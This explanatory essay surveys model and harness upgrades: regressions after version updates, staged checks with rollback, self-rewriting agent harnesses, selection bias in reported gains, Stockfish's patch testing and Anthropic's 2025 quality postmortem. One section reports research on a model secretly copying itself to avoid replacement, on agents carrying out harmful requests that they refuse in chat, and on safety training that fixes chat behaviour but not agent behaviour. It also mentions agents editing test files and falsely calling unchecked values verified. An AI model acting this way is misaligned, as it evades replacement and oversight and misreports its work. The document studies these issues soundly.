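If an owner could predict which cases an update will break, the system could send those cases to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On six benchmarks, the new versions failed between 2.6 and 55.2 percent of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. The highest figure comes from a Mistral update that raised the average mathematics score by 1.8 points. Some of these failures don't reflect lost ability. On one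 set of advanced science questions, the models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so many of the old versions' correct answers were probably luck.

The best warning sign depended on the task and the update. On multiple-choice questions, it was low confidence in the new model's answer. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text often helped. This requires running both models and access to their internal numbers, which companies with closed models don't provide. Combining several signs rarely worked better than using the best one.

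Regressions are also harder to predict in use than in a test. Sheng and Lu measured how well a sign predicts them by the chance that it ranks a random regression above a random other case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a large multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old model had answered correctly. But an owner without an answer key doesn't know which questions those are, and on all questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

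In three tests, researchers sent the riskiest 10 percent of cases back to the old model. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in one test, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The third test had 164 programming problems, so the gain amounts to about three, and the researchers had chosen the warning signs after seeing the results.

### Checking upgrades and undoing them

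Instead of predicting failures case by case, an owner can test each upgrade in stages and keep the old version ready. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried this on a simulated robot arm with separate modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. They built good upgrades and four types of faulty ones, each matched by a check:

- **Interface:** the faulty upgrade expects different inputs or gives different outputs. The check compares the declared formats and dependencies of the two versions.
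- **Policy:** the faulty upgrade asks for more access than the old module had. The check compares its permissions with the current rules.
- **Behavior:** the faulty upgrade moves more aggressively or retries too often. The check compares records of how both versions act.
- **Recovery:** the faulty upgrade makes it harder to stop the arm or restore the old module. The check tests whether those procedures still work.

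The paper's gripper example shows why one check is not enough. A new grasping module succeeds more often but grips 40 percent harder and skips an optional alignment step. Each movement stays within the safety limits, so rules about single actions don't block the module. But the procedure for restoring the old module relied on the alignment step, so the upgrade makes a failure harder to undo.

An upgrade that passes the checks goes first to a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then through a shadow run, in which it receives the same inputs as the old module while the old module controls the arm. The system installs the upgrade only after these steps, then continues to monitor it and can roll back to the old module.

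The checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 good ones. The six faulty upgrades they missed had scores close to the threshold, and the paper reports that later stages caught such cases. Shadow runs revealed 40 percent of the problems found in the two trial stages, including all the cases of unstable retrying, which the sandbox had missed. The table shows the arm's performance after six rounds of upgrades, averaged over 15 runs.

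| Approach | Tasks completed | Installed upgrades that led to unsafe behavior | Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original modules | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every upgrade | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Check every upgrade | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

By Qin and colleagues' own averages, checking preserved 1.9 of the 7.4 points of benefit from upgrading, or about a quarter, although they write that it preserved most of the benefit. The results varied so much between runs that the true loss could be much smaller or larger. The computing time was small, at 2 to 5 seconds per upgrade in the more realistic physics simulation.

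The experiment's figures for wrongly rejected upgrades are also hard to reconcile. In a separate test under three sets of safety rules, the system caught every faulty upgrade, but the paper reports an error rate of 54 to 64 percent under the label "false accept". It attributes the higher figures to stricter rules, which rejected more upgrades, including good ones. If the figures count wrong rejections, the system rejected more than half of the good upgrades, although it wrongly rejected none in the first test.

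When the researchers disturbed the arm after an upgrade, for example by adding noise to its sensors, rollback worked in about 80 percent of attempts. That is a high failure rate for a final safeguard. The researchers had also designed the faults to match their checks, and an upgrade that an AI system writes for itself may fail in a way nobody has anticipated. For an agent with external memory, restoring the old model would not remove the notes that the new one had written.

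### Safety tests and new harnesses

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model in a few sentences and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will behave. If this is right, a model that has passed such a test may need to be tested again whenever its owner puts it in a new harness.

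They point to four differences between answering questions and working in a harness. The agent's input is longer and messier, its output leads to actions, those actions affect its next input, and the harness adds planning and memory. For example, a tester might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would receive an email about the new model mixed in with lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office chat. Nobody would point out the conflict or list copying as an option.

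Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests often carried them out when run as agents, even when no one used a trick to get around their training. Kumar and colleagues found something similar for agents that use a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a badly behaved model standard safety training, which corrected its behavior in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

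The paper's less relevant evidence includes cases in which a harness greatly raised a model's scores on puzzles or engineering tasks. These cases matter less because a harness can make a model more capable without changing what it refuses to do. A harness can also make an agent safer, for instance by blocking dangerous commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and regard the question as open. The evidence is enough to show that a good result in chat does not guarantee a good result in an agent, but nobody knows how large the difference usually is.

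Training a model for safety inside a harness would help, but its good behavior might then depend on that harness, just as some of the coding models' skill at fixing bugs depended on theirs. Customers who use a company's model over the internet can also put it in harnesses the company has never seen.

Testing every combination of model and harness is the cautious approach, but it makes modular upgrades less convenient. Five models and four harnesses make 20 combinations. A sixth model adds four more, and a fifth harness then adds six. An agent that rewrites its harness every day would need a new safety test every day, unless its developers can establish which kinds of change don't affect its safety.

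## Agents that rewrite their own components

A coding agent can edit its own harness as it would any other program, because the harness consists of text and code.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July, write θ (theta) for a model's weights and Σ (sigma) for the harness. An agent can then improve in two ways:

new weights: (θₜ, Σ) → (θₜ₊₁, Σ)

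new harness: (θ, Σₜ) → (θ, Σₜ₊₁)

According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the harness are usually faster and easier to undo, while changes to the weights take longer but consolidate what the agent has learned. The experiments below all keep the weights (θ) fixed, so their gains must come from the harness (Σ).

### From a failed run to a new rule

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one upgrade from start to finish. The paper's system, RiseHarness, was improving a harness for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

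1. **Run tasks.** The agent attempted 100 hard command-line tasks four times each. In one of them, it had to build a web service from a specification stored as an image.
2. **Read the traces.** A trace records what the model read, wrote and did. RiseHarness concentrates on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails with the same harness. In a failed run of the image task, the agent had read the image with one setting of a text-recognition program and then called the numbers verified. In a successful run, it enlarged parts of the image, tried four settings and got a different number.
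3. **Propose an edit.** After searching other projects for similar mechanisms, the system proposed a control rule. When the agent declares a task finished, the harness checks whether an important value rests on a single method of reading. If it does, the harness sends the agent back once to check the value another way.
4. **Test it.** With the new rule, the agent passed 239 of 400 runs. The previous harness had passed 230.
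5. **Keep or reject it.** Because 239 is more than 230, the system adopted the rule and used the new traces for the next round.

Diagnosing a failure is hard to automate, and an agent that relies on its own diagnosis will often repair the wrong thing. In *EvoGroup*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain their doubtful answers before seeing the correct ones, then compared the explanations with a full analysis of the traces. DeepSeek-V4-Flash located the problem in the same place as the analysis 84 percent of the time but agreed on the cause only 49 percent of the time, and the evidence in the trace supported its diagnosis in only 7 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better on the cause (62 percent) and the evidence (17 percent).

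The fourth step needs a reliable score. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb but depended on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules. Current systems use automatic tests instead, which are available in programming benchmarks but not for many other kinds of work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel Machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Useful changes to a coding agent rarely come with such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. An agent edits its own source code, and a benchmark measures the result.

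The system keeps an archive of the agents it has produced instead of only the current best one. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring, and the parent writes a modified version of itself. A working version joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. This lets the system make two changes that help only in combination, because the first can stay in the archive until a descendant adds the second.

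The share of SWE-bench issues solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent, and the score on Polyglot, a programming benchmark in several languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The edits included better tools for changing files and better handling of long contexts. Versions of the experiment without the archive did worse, and so did versions in which the original agent wrote all the edits. The second comparison suggests that the modified agents had become better at modifying agents, which bears directly on whether self-made upgrades speed up the next ones. One would most expect such an effect in this setting, because the agents were getting better at programming and modifying an agent is itself a programming task.

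Most of the 2026 systems instead use a separate, fixed program to improve the harness of the agent that does the tasks, so a better harness doesn't automatically make that program better at improving harnesses.

### Gains on held-out tasks

The simplest way for an agent that rewrites its own components to raise its score is to write hints for the test tasks. *HARNESS COMPASS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate intended to prevent this by rejecting any edit that names a particular task, test or private function. Each edit must state a general rule and when that rule applies.

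The HarnessCompass system also asks the agent what was missing from the harness, and discards complaints that the traces don't support. It then develops two new harnesses in parallel. One changes only tools and other executable parts, and the other changes only prompts, memory and other guidance. The system takes the better one and adds compatible edits from the other. All the roles used GPT-5.4, and the original harness had one tool and a short prompt. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved. AHE is an earlier method.

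| Harness | Rounds | 50 issues used for improvement | 450 held-out issues | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 54.0 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| AHE | 20 | 63.0 | 54.7 | 55.5 |
| Gate only | 2 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Gate and agent feedback | 12 | 66.0 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| Complete HarnessCompass | 5 | 66.0 | 60.4 | 61.0 |

AHE gained 9.0 points on the 50 issues it had worked with but only 3.1 on the held-out issues. HarnessCompass kept more of its gain on the held-out issues, 8.8 of 12.0 points. The last two rows have identical scores on the 50 issues but differ by 4.6 points on the held-out ones, so nobody could have picked the better harness from the score that guided the improvement.

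HarnessCompass accepts or rejects each round based on the score of the better parallel version, before testing the merged harness. If the merged edits interfere with each other, the problem shows up only in the next round.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the finished harness to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without further changes. Sonnet's score on all 500 issues rose from 70.0 to 73.8 percent. On the held-out issues it gained 3.4 points, compared with 8.8 for GPT-5.4. Sonnet, the stronger model, had fewer failures left to fix, but that explains only part of the difference, because the new harness multiplied GPT-5.4's odds of success by 1.43 and Sonnet's by 1.18. The upgrade was partly general and probably partly specific to GPT-5.4.

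### What the edits repair

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) ran the same improvement procedure on all 24 combinations of eight programming languages and three models. Each combination had three rounds, 20 issues to learn from and 50 held-out issues. Most of the resulting harnesses beat the minimal one they started from, and 14 matched or beat the human-designed mini-SWE-agent.

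Many of the edits corrected avoidable mistakes. Some agents changed a test file, which then conflicted with the hidden tests and spoiled a correct repair. Others submitted code that did not compile, or never ran the relevant test. In C++, compilation failures made up 70 percent of the mistakes that the researchers' main detectors found. In Python, the agents rarely made any of these mistakes, and the new harnesses did not improve results with any model. GPT-5-mini also made few of them and gained little in any language. Its failures came from not finding the faulty code or failing to work out a repair. Yang and colleagues developed this explanation for the uneven gains after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

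They found no case in which a new harness enabled a repair that the model could not otherwise have produced. RiseHarness shows much the same pattern. For DeepSeek, the share of tasks solved in all four runs rose from 37 to 51 percent, while the share solved at least once rose only from 71 to 73 percent. The new harness mostly made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. If that is all a harness can do, the gains are limited. DeepSeek's original agent averaged 56.75 percent, and it would have reached 71 percent if it had solved every task in all four runs that it solved in at least one. Tools that give the agent information it didn't have before could raise this limit.

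The harnesses for different languages contained similar general advice but different commands and file paths. To measure how well they transferred, Yang and colleagues calculated

retention = (score with borrowed harness − original score) / (score with native harness − original score)

Across 20 pairs of languages, using one language's harness on the other helped in 18 but fell short of the other language's own harness in 14, with an average retention of 0.63. The lowest retention was −2.30, for a JavaScript harness used on TypeScript. That harness had the agent run the tests but not check that the code compiled, since JavaScript needs no such step. Running the tests in C++ or Java compiles the code anyway, but TypeScript's test programs often skip the type check, so the agent could pass its own tests and still submit code that the benchmark rejected.

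Wang and colleagues tested whether harnesses transfer between models by swapping the final ones that RiseHarness had produced for GPT-6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RiseHarness had worked only with Terminal-Bench Hard. The table gives the percentage of runs passed.

| Model | Benchmark | Original harness | Harness evolved for this model | Harness evolved for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | Terminal-Bench Hard | 50.25 | 55.50 | 52.75 |
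| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.65 | 81.74 | 75.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench Hard | 56.75 | 64.00 | 58.25 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.19 | 75.28 | 73.03 |

Each model did better with its own harness than with the other model's on both benchmarks. In three of the four cases, the other model's harness gave between a fifth and a half of the gain that the model's own harness gave, and in the fourth it was worse than no upgrade. DeepSeek's harness mainly adds checks before the agent may declare a task finished. GPT-6-sol's harness restores lost terminal sessions and shows the agent which files it has changed.

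A harness evolved with one model can lower another model's scores. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, evolved harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5 for programming, text classification, office work and engineering design. When Gemini 3.8 Flash took over, its initial scores in all four domains were 0.6 to 5.5 points lower than with the original harness. One remedy is to improve a harness for several models at once. In text classification, a harness built from the results of three models averaged 75.24, about the same as separate harnesses for each model (75.20).

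### One evolved component at a time

Xu and colleagues tested how separable the upgrades are. Their agent answers questions about long group chats, such as who decided something and whether the decision later changed. The system revised the harness using 720 questions and kept 1,680 for testing. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on the test questions rose from 71.07 to 89.58 percent. The researchers then put one evolved component at a time into the original harness.

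| Evolved component | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Tools | 10.90 |
| Prompt | 7.41 |
| Memory | 1.47 |
| Middleware (code that checks or changes what passes between model and tools) | 1.27 |
| Skills (stored instructions for kinds of task) | 0.86 |
| *Sum of the separate gains* | *21.91* |
| *All five together* | *18.51* |

Together the components gained 3.4 points less than the sum of their individual gains. Some shortfall is expected even without overlap, because a harness that already answers most questions correctly has less room to improve. A model in which each component multiplies the odds of a correct answer by its own factor accounts for this. The factor is 1.85 for tools, 1.48 for the prompt, and between 1.04 and 1.08 for each of the other three. Applying all five factors predicts a score of 89.0 percent, close to the actual 89.6, so the components hardly interact on this scale.

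This is good evidence that components can be replaced separately, at least for this task. It is a little surprising, because the system had developed the five components together and an evolved prompt could have depended on tools that the original harness lacked. The gains from memory, middleware and skills are small enough that chance could account for much of them. Xu and colleagues also tested only additions to the old harness. Reverting one component at a time in the new harness would show whether the others depend on it.

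### Writing upgrades and profiting from them

When an agent does better after updating its harness, the gain could come from the model that wrote the new instructions or from the model that uses them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having one model write the updates and another do the tasks. They measured a model's updating ability as the average gain its updates bring to three fixed agents, and its ability to benefit as the largest gain it gets from updates by any of three fixed writers.

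Seven models wrote updates for three benchmarks, and the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, which tests the use of stored skills, updates from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest average gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the agent repeatedly failed to filter a set of records. Both models wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and either skill fixed the problem.

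The benefit varied much more. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified and, in the last two columns, how agents used skills on SkillsBench.

| Model doing the tasks | Issues solved before updates | Gain in points | Runs that loaded a skill | Loaded skills followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
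| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

Models of middling ability gained most on SWE-bench. The weakest often failed to load a skill, or loaded it but followed its instructions less closely as the task went on. The strongest had less room to improve. The pattern is less regular on the other benchmarks. On SkillsBench, for example, Opus and Qwen3-32B both gained 5.8 points.

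If a model's skill at tasks has little to do with its skill at writing upgrades, better agents won't write better upgrades, and self-improvement won't accelerate. But the experiment may understate the differences between writers. Two of the three agents used to test the updates were Opus and Sonnet, which gained little on SWE-bench regardless of which model wrote the updates. The updates also consisted mainly of instructions, and writing a new tool or control program may require more skill. Yu and colleagues found larger gains in programming when Opus 5.5 replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model that both proposed and selected edits. Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite code, also suggest that better agents write better upgrades.

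### Curves that cannot fall

Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, ran an improvement loop on the ten hardest tasks in a legal benchmark. The scores of successive harnesses went up and down by several points, but the published curve shows only the best accepted score so far. With GPT-5.4-mini in OpenAI's Codex, that curve rises from 45.3 to 55.8 percent. Geng and Liu write that keeping only the best score "converts this noise into a monotone, non-decreasing climb", which it would do even if none of the edits had any effect.

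Suppose ten harnesses are equally good and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The best of the ten scores will be too high by about 1.54σ on average. The excess is 1.16σ for five harnesses and 1.87σ for twenty. If σ is 3 points, a series of useless edits will appear to gain 4.6 points in ten attempts and another point in the next ten. The apparent gains rise quickly and then level off, as real improvements with diminishing returns would.

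Some of the 10.5-point gain in the legal experiment may be real, and rerunning the first and last harnesses would show how much. Geng and Liu also cite the fact that two different models finished within 0.4 points of each other, but selection pushes up both curves. They report gains of 6 to 14 points on the full benchmark with four models. It isn't clear that this tested the system on new work, because its library has 1,251 skills, the same as the number of tasks in the benchmark, although the researchers did try to remove task-specific content from the skills.

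RiseHarness gives a rare measurement of the noise. The system adopted a harness that had passed 239 of 400 runs, and the same code passed 256 when Wang and colleagues ran it again. The difference of 17 runs is nearly twice the nine-run margin on which the system had adopted the last edit. The main results and the ablations both use the higher score, 64.00 percent. The system produced a harness that scored 57.00 percent without detailed records of what the harness did, and one that scored 58.50 percent without the search through other projects. These components therefore appear to add 7.0 and 5.5 percentage points, but they would add only 2.75 and 1.25 if the comparison used the complete system's earlier score of 59.75 percent.

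Choosing which version to report can also introduce selection bias. In Wang and colleagues' main results, DeepSeek gained 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, rising from 72.19 to 79.49 percent, but they picked this intermediate version because it did best on that benchmark. The final version, which the loop selected using other tasks, gained 3.1 points. Lin and colleagues' measure of benefit has a milder form of the problem because it takes the largest of three gains, which could partly explain the strong models' gains of 2 to 3 points on SWE-bench.

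Held-out tasks measure an agent's improvement fairly only if nobody uses them to choose a version. Even then, a single improvement run may do well by luck, because the loop could find different edits if run again. Comparing two methods fairly requires repeating the whole process several times for each, which is expensive and therefore uncommon.

### Whether the gains continue

Xu and colleagues report how many answers changed in each round, so readers can follow the score without keeping only the best version. The table covers the 720 questions used for improvement.

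| Round | DeepSeek: newly right | DeepSeek: newly wrong | DeepSeek: total right | GPT-5.5: newly right | GPT-5.5: newly wrong | GPT-5.5: total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 503 | | | 542 |
| 1 | 124 | 34 | 593 | 81 | 36 | 587 |
| 2 | 73 | 32 | 634 | 39 | 42 | 584 |
| 3 | 38 | 53 | 619 | 42 | 44 | 582 |
| 4 | 45 | 49 | 615 | 51 | 33 | 600 |
| 5 | 53 | 44 | 624 | 47 | 42 | 605 |

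DeepSeek reached its best score after two rounds. Each later round corrected dozens of answers but made about as many correct answers wrong. GPT-5.5 stopped improving for two rounds, then improved again. Some answers would have changed even without an edit.

The gains also didn't always carry over to new material. On a second group-chat benchmark, GPT-5.5's evolved harness raised its score from 61.88 to 63.89 percent, but DeepSeek's score fell from 74.09 to 71.14 percent with its evolved harness.

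Yu and colleagues asked whether a record of past attempts would help a loop continue after such a change. For each problem in the harness, their system records the attempted fixes, the reasons for them, the tasks they were predicted to fix and the results. The programs that propose and select edits both read this record before each round. It shows which accepted edits didn't work as predicted, information that the finished harness alone doesn't contain.

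They repeated the main experiment ten times, each time evolving a new harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They then continued from each harness on the harder Terminal-Bench 4, once with the record and once without it. Both continuations ran for ten rounds, with access to the results of their own earlier rounds. The average held-out score started at 18.36 percent. It reached 19.33 without the record and 21.70 with it, an advantage of 2.36 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.05 to 3.68). The record helped in nine of the ten pairs, but the difference ranged from −0.61 to 5.46 points, so a single pair could have shown anything from a slight loss to a much larger gain than the average.

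The record helped with one inherited rule, which had the harness check whether the agent's commands had run successfully before letting it finish. The program with the record, which explained why the rule existed, kept it and added a check on whether a workable solution was also the best one. The program without the record made the rule stricter, had to repair it twice because agents could no longer finish, and misidentified it as its own addition.

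This is some of the best evidence that earlier upgrades can make later ones more productive. The average gain was 3.3 points with the record and 1.0 without it, starting from the same harness and using the same number of rounds. But the experiment covers only one change of benchmark, and the procedure for proposing and selecting edits stayed the same throughout, so the results can't show whether the advantage would grow with each further step.

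A longer sequence, run only once, covers four Gemini models on held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The "fresh" harness starts over with each model. The "inherited" harness continues from the previous model's harness and record, except in the first row, where there is no previous model.

| Model | Original harness | Fresh | Inherited | Inherited minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 4.6 |
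| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2 | 88.9 | 90.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 5.1 |

The inherited harness beat a fresh one with the second and third models and did slightly worse with the fourth. The last column doesn't grow steadily, as it might if harness improvements accumulated across generations, although scores near 100 leave less room for growth. The inherited harness removed a larger share of failures with each model, from 6 percent with the first to 50 percent with the last. The fresh harness did too, from 4 to 57 percent, so the trend doesn't depend on inheritance. Most of the rise from 17.8 to 94.8 percent came from the models. Gemini 4 Argon already scored 89.7 percent with the original harness, and that gain came from changes to θ, which none of these loops could make.

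## Upgrade records of deployed products

Most of the experiments described so far lasted days or weeks and used tasks chosen by researchers. A deployed product goes through years of upgrades, on hardware its owners already have and on whatever work its users give it. Its record can show whether gains continue over many releases, whether promised upgrades arrive, and what happens to people who relied on the old version. It can also reveal faults that spoil one answer in a hundred, which are hard to detect with a benchmark of a few hundred tasks.

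These records are hard to interpret because companies seldom change one thing at a time. Three upgrades, A, B and C, allow eight combinations, including none at all. A company that installs them in that order tries only four: no upgrades, A, A with B, and all three. Its record shows what B added to a system that already had A, but not what B would have done alone. If the company installs all three on the same day, its record covers only the system with no upgrades and the system with all three.

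### How Stockfish tests a patch

The developers of the chess engine Stockfish test each change separately before it enters the program. Anyone can propose a change to the code. A public system called Fishtest then plays the changed engine against the current one on volunteers' computers. Stockfish's guide *Creating my first test* tells contributors never to put several ideas into one test.

Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It compares two hypotheses: that the patch is worth x Elo points, and that it is worth a larger number, y. As the games come in, it calculates

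LLR = ln(probability of these results if the patch is worth y / probability of these results if it is worth x)

This log-likelihood ratio (LLR) starts at 0 and rises when the patched engine does well. Fishtest accepts the patch if the ratio reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the ratio falls to −2.94. Since e^2.94 is about 19, a patch passes once the results are about 19 times as likely if it is worth y as if it is worth x. A patch worth exactly x has about a 5 percent chance of passing, and one worth exactly y has about the same chance of failing. Tests of clearly good or bad patches finish early, which leaves more computing time for the doubtful ones.

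Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes two refinements. Fishtest scores games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins, which takes far fewer games than scoring each game separately. It also measures x and y in normalized Elo, a scale on which the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many games end in draws.

A patch normally has to pass two Fishtest tests, one in games with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move and one in games six times as long, but the gain can be small. Xu's *Introduce TT Move History Double Extensions* (2025), which changes when the engine searches a move more deeply, passed one test after 74,918 games and another after 111,706, with measured gains of about 1.5 and 1.3 Elo. That advantage corresponds to an expected score of 50.2 percent against the previous version. On a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, the standard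 error of a score near 50 percent is about 2.2 points, more than ten times the 0.2-point advantage.

The bounds in those two tests were 0 to 2 and 0.5 to 2.5. A useless patch, worth exactly 0, has a 5 percent chance of passing the test with the looser bounds and a smaller chance of passing the stricter one, so fewer than one in 400 would pass both. The loops that rewrite agents' harnesses have much weaker protection against useless edits. RiseHarness, for example, adopted its last edit on a margin smaller than the difference between two runs of the same code.

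Hanson predicted that programs which people keep adapting will rot, and Stockfish's rules work against that. A patch that adds a lot of complexity has to bring a large benefit, whereas a patch that only removes code is tested with easier bounds. One patch in the guide removed a few lines of code that applied a multiplier in the evaluation of positions, and it had to pass with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25. It passed after about 129,000 games. The simpler engine scored about 1.9 Elo better than the original in the 38,008 short games and about 0.5 Elo better in the 91,232 long ones.

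Testing ideas one at a time can miss two changes that help only in combination. The rules therefore let a contributor combine two trivial patches and test the pair if both failed with positive or nearly positive scores, but larger ideas must pass on their own.

### A network in place of hand-written rules

To choose a move, Stockfish searches through possible continuations and assigns a value to the positions it reaches. Until August 2020, it calculated these values using rules that experts had written and tuned with Fishtest. The developers then added a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", which programmers had first developed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A typical move requires recalculating only part of the network, so the network runs well on ordinary processors.

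Both versions of Stockfish's evaluation function take a chess position and return a number, so the developers could compare them in an otherwise unchanged engine. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the neural network version gained 92.8 Elo (±2.1) over 60,000 games on one processor thread, and 89.5 Elo (±2.0) over 40,000 longer games on eight threads. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new engine examined half as many positions per second. A developer who judged the component by its speed would therefore have rejected one of the engine's best upgrades.

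The developers kept the hand-written rules in the program, unchanged, for five releases. They hoped the old code would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it didn't. In July 2023 they removed this code, which made up about a quarter of the engine, as they explain in a note reprinted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network. The gap had grown from about 90 points partly because developers kept improving the network, and possibly also because later changes to the search suited the network.

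Stockfish has continued to improve, though not at a steady rate. Version 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 Elo stronger than version 7 from 2016, a gain of about 80 a year. The announcements of versions 16, 17 and 18 report gains of up to 50, 46 and 46 Elo over the previous major version. That is a total of at most 142 Elo in the nearly four years between version 15 in April 2022 and version 18 in January 2026, less than half the earlier pace. Version 19 added up to 44 Elo later in 2026.

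Part of the slowdown may come from measuring progress in Elo. As two engines approach perfect play, more of their games end in draws, so a real improvement produces a smaller Elo difference. Computational efficiency still improved substantially, with version 17 able to analyze games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. The Elo figures also come from games between versions of the same engine, which tend to inflate gains.

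A major release still bundles many upgrades. Version 18 combined new inputs for the network, a better search and code for newer processor instructions, so its 46 points can't be divided among them. Readers can look up the tests of individual upgrades, which few commercial products allow. Version 19 also dropped a second, smaller network introduced in version 16.1. This made the engine stronger in positions where the small network had done badly, so even a component that once helped needs retesting as the rest of the system changes.

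### One model on three kinds of chip

Stockfish's developers also try to win more games by making the engine faster. They have to confirm each speedup on several machines, because a change that speeds up one processor may slow down another. Companies that run large language models have a harder problem, because changing how the chips compute may alter the model's answers as well as its speed.

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for equally good answers from all of them. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to a routing error, a wrong setting on TPU servers and a compiler fault, which overlapped.

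The routing error began on August 5, when about 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. These servers gave worse answers to short requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

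About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even at a steady error rate of 0.8 percent, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouted request, if each request were routed independently. In practice, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services had far fewer misrouted requests.

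The wrong setting reached the TPU servers on August 25. An optimization meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic does not say what share of requests was affected. An incident notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* gives a duration of 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1.

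The compiler fault involved numerical precision. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic's models calculate these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's arithmetic unit works in 32 bits. To save time, the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, may convert some steps to 32 bits and leave others at 16.

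Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.3012. A 32-bit step keeps this value, while a 16-bit step rounds it to 0.3008. If the software then keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.3012, it discards the most likely one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that such a mismatch sometimes made the most likely token disappear, and they added a workaround.

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic's engineers deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also hidden a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected some requests to Sonnet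 4 and Opus 3. The engineers eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

As in the example of the temperature sensor, repairing one component made the system worse. The case also shows that processors can't always be swapped freely, because a fault in the low-level software for one kind of chip can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. But the routing error could have happened even if the system had used only one kind of chip.

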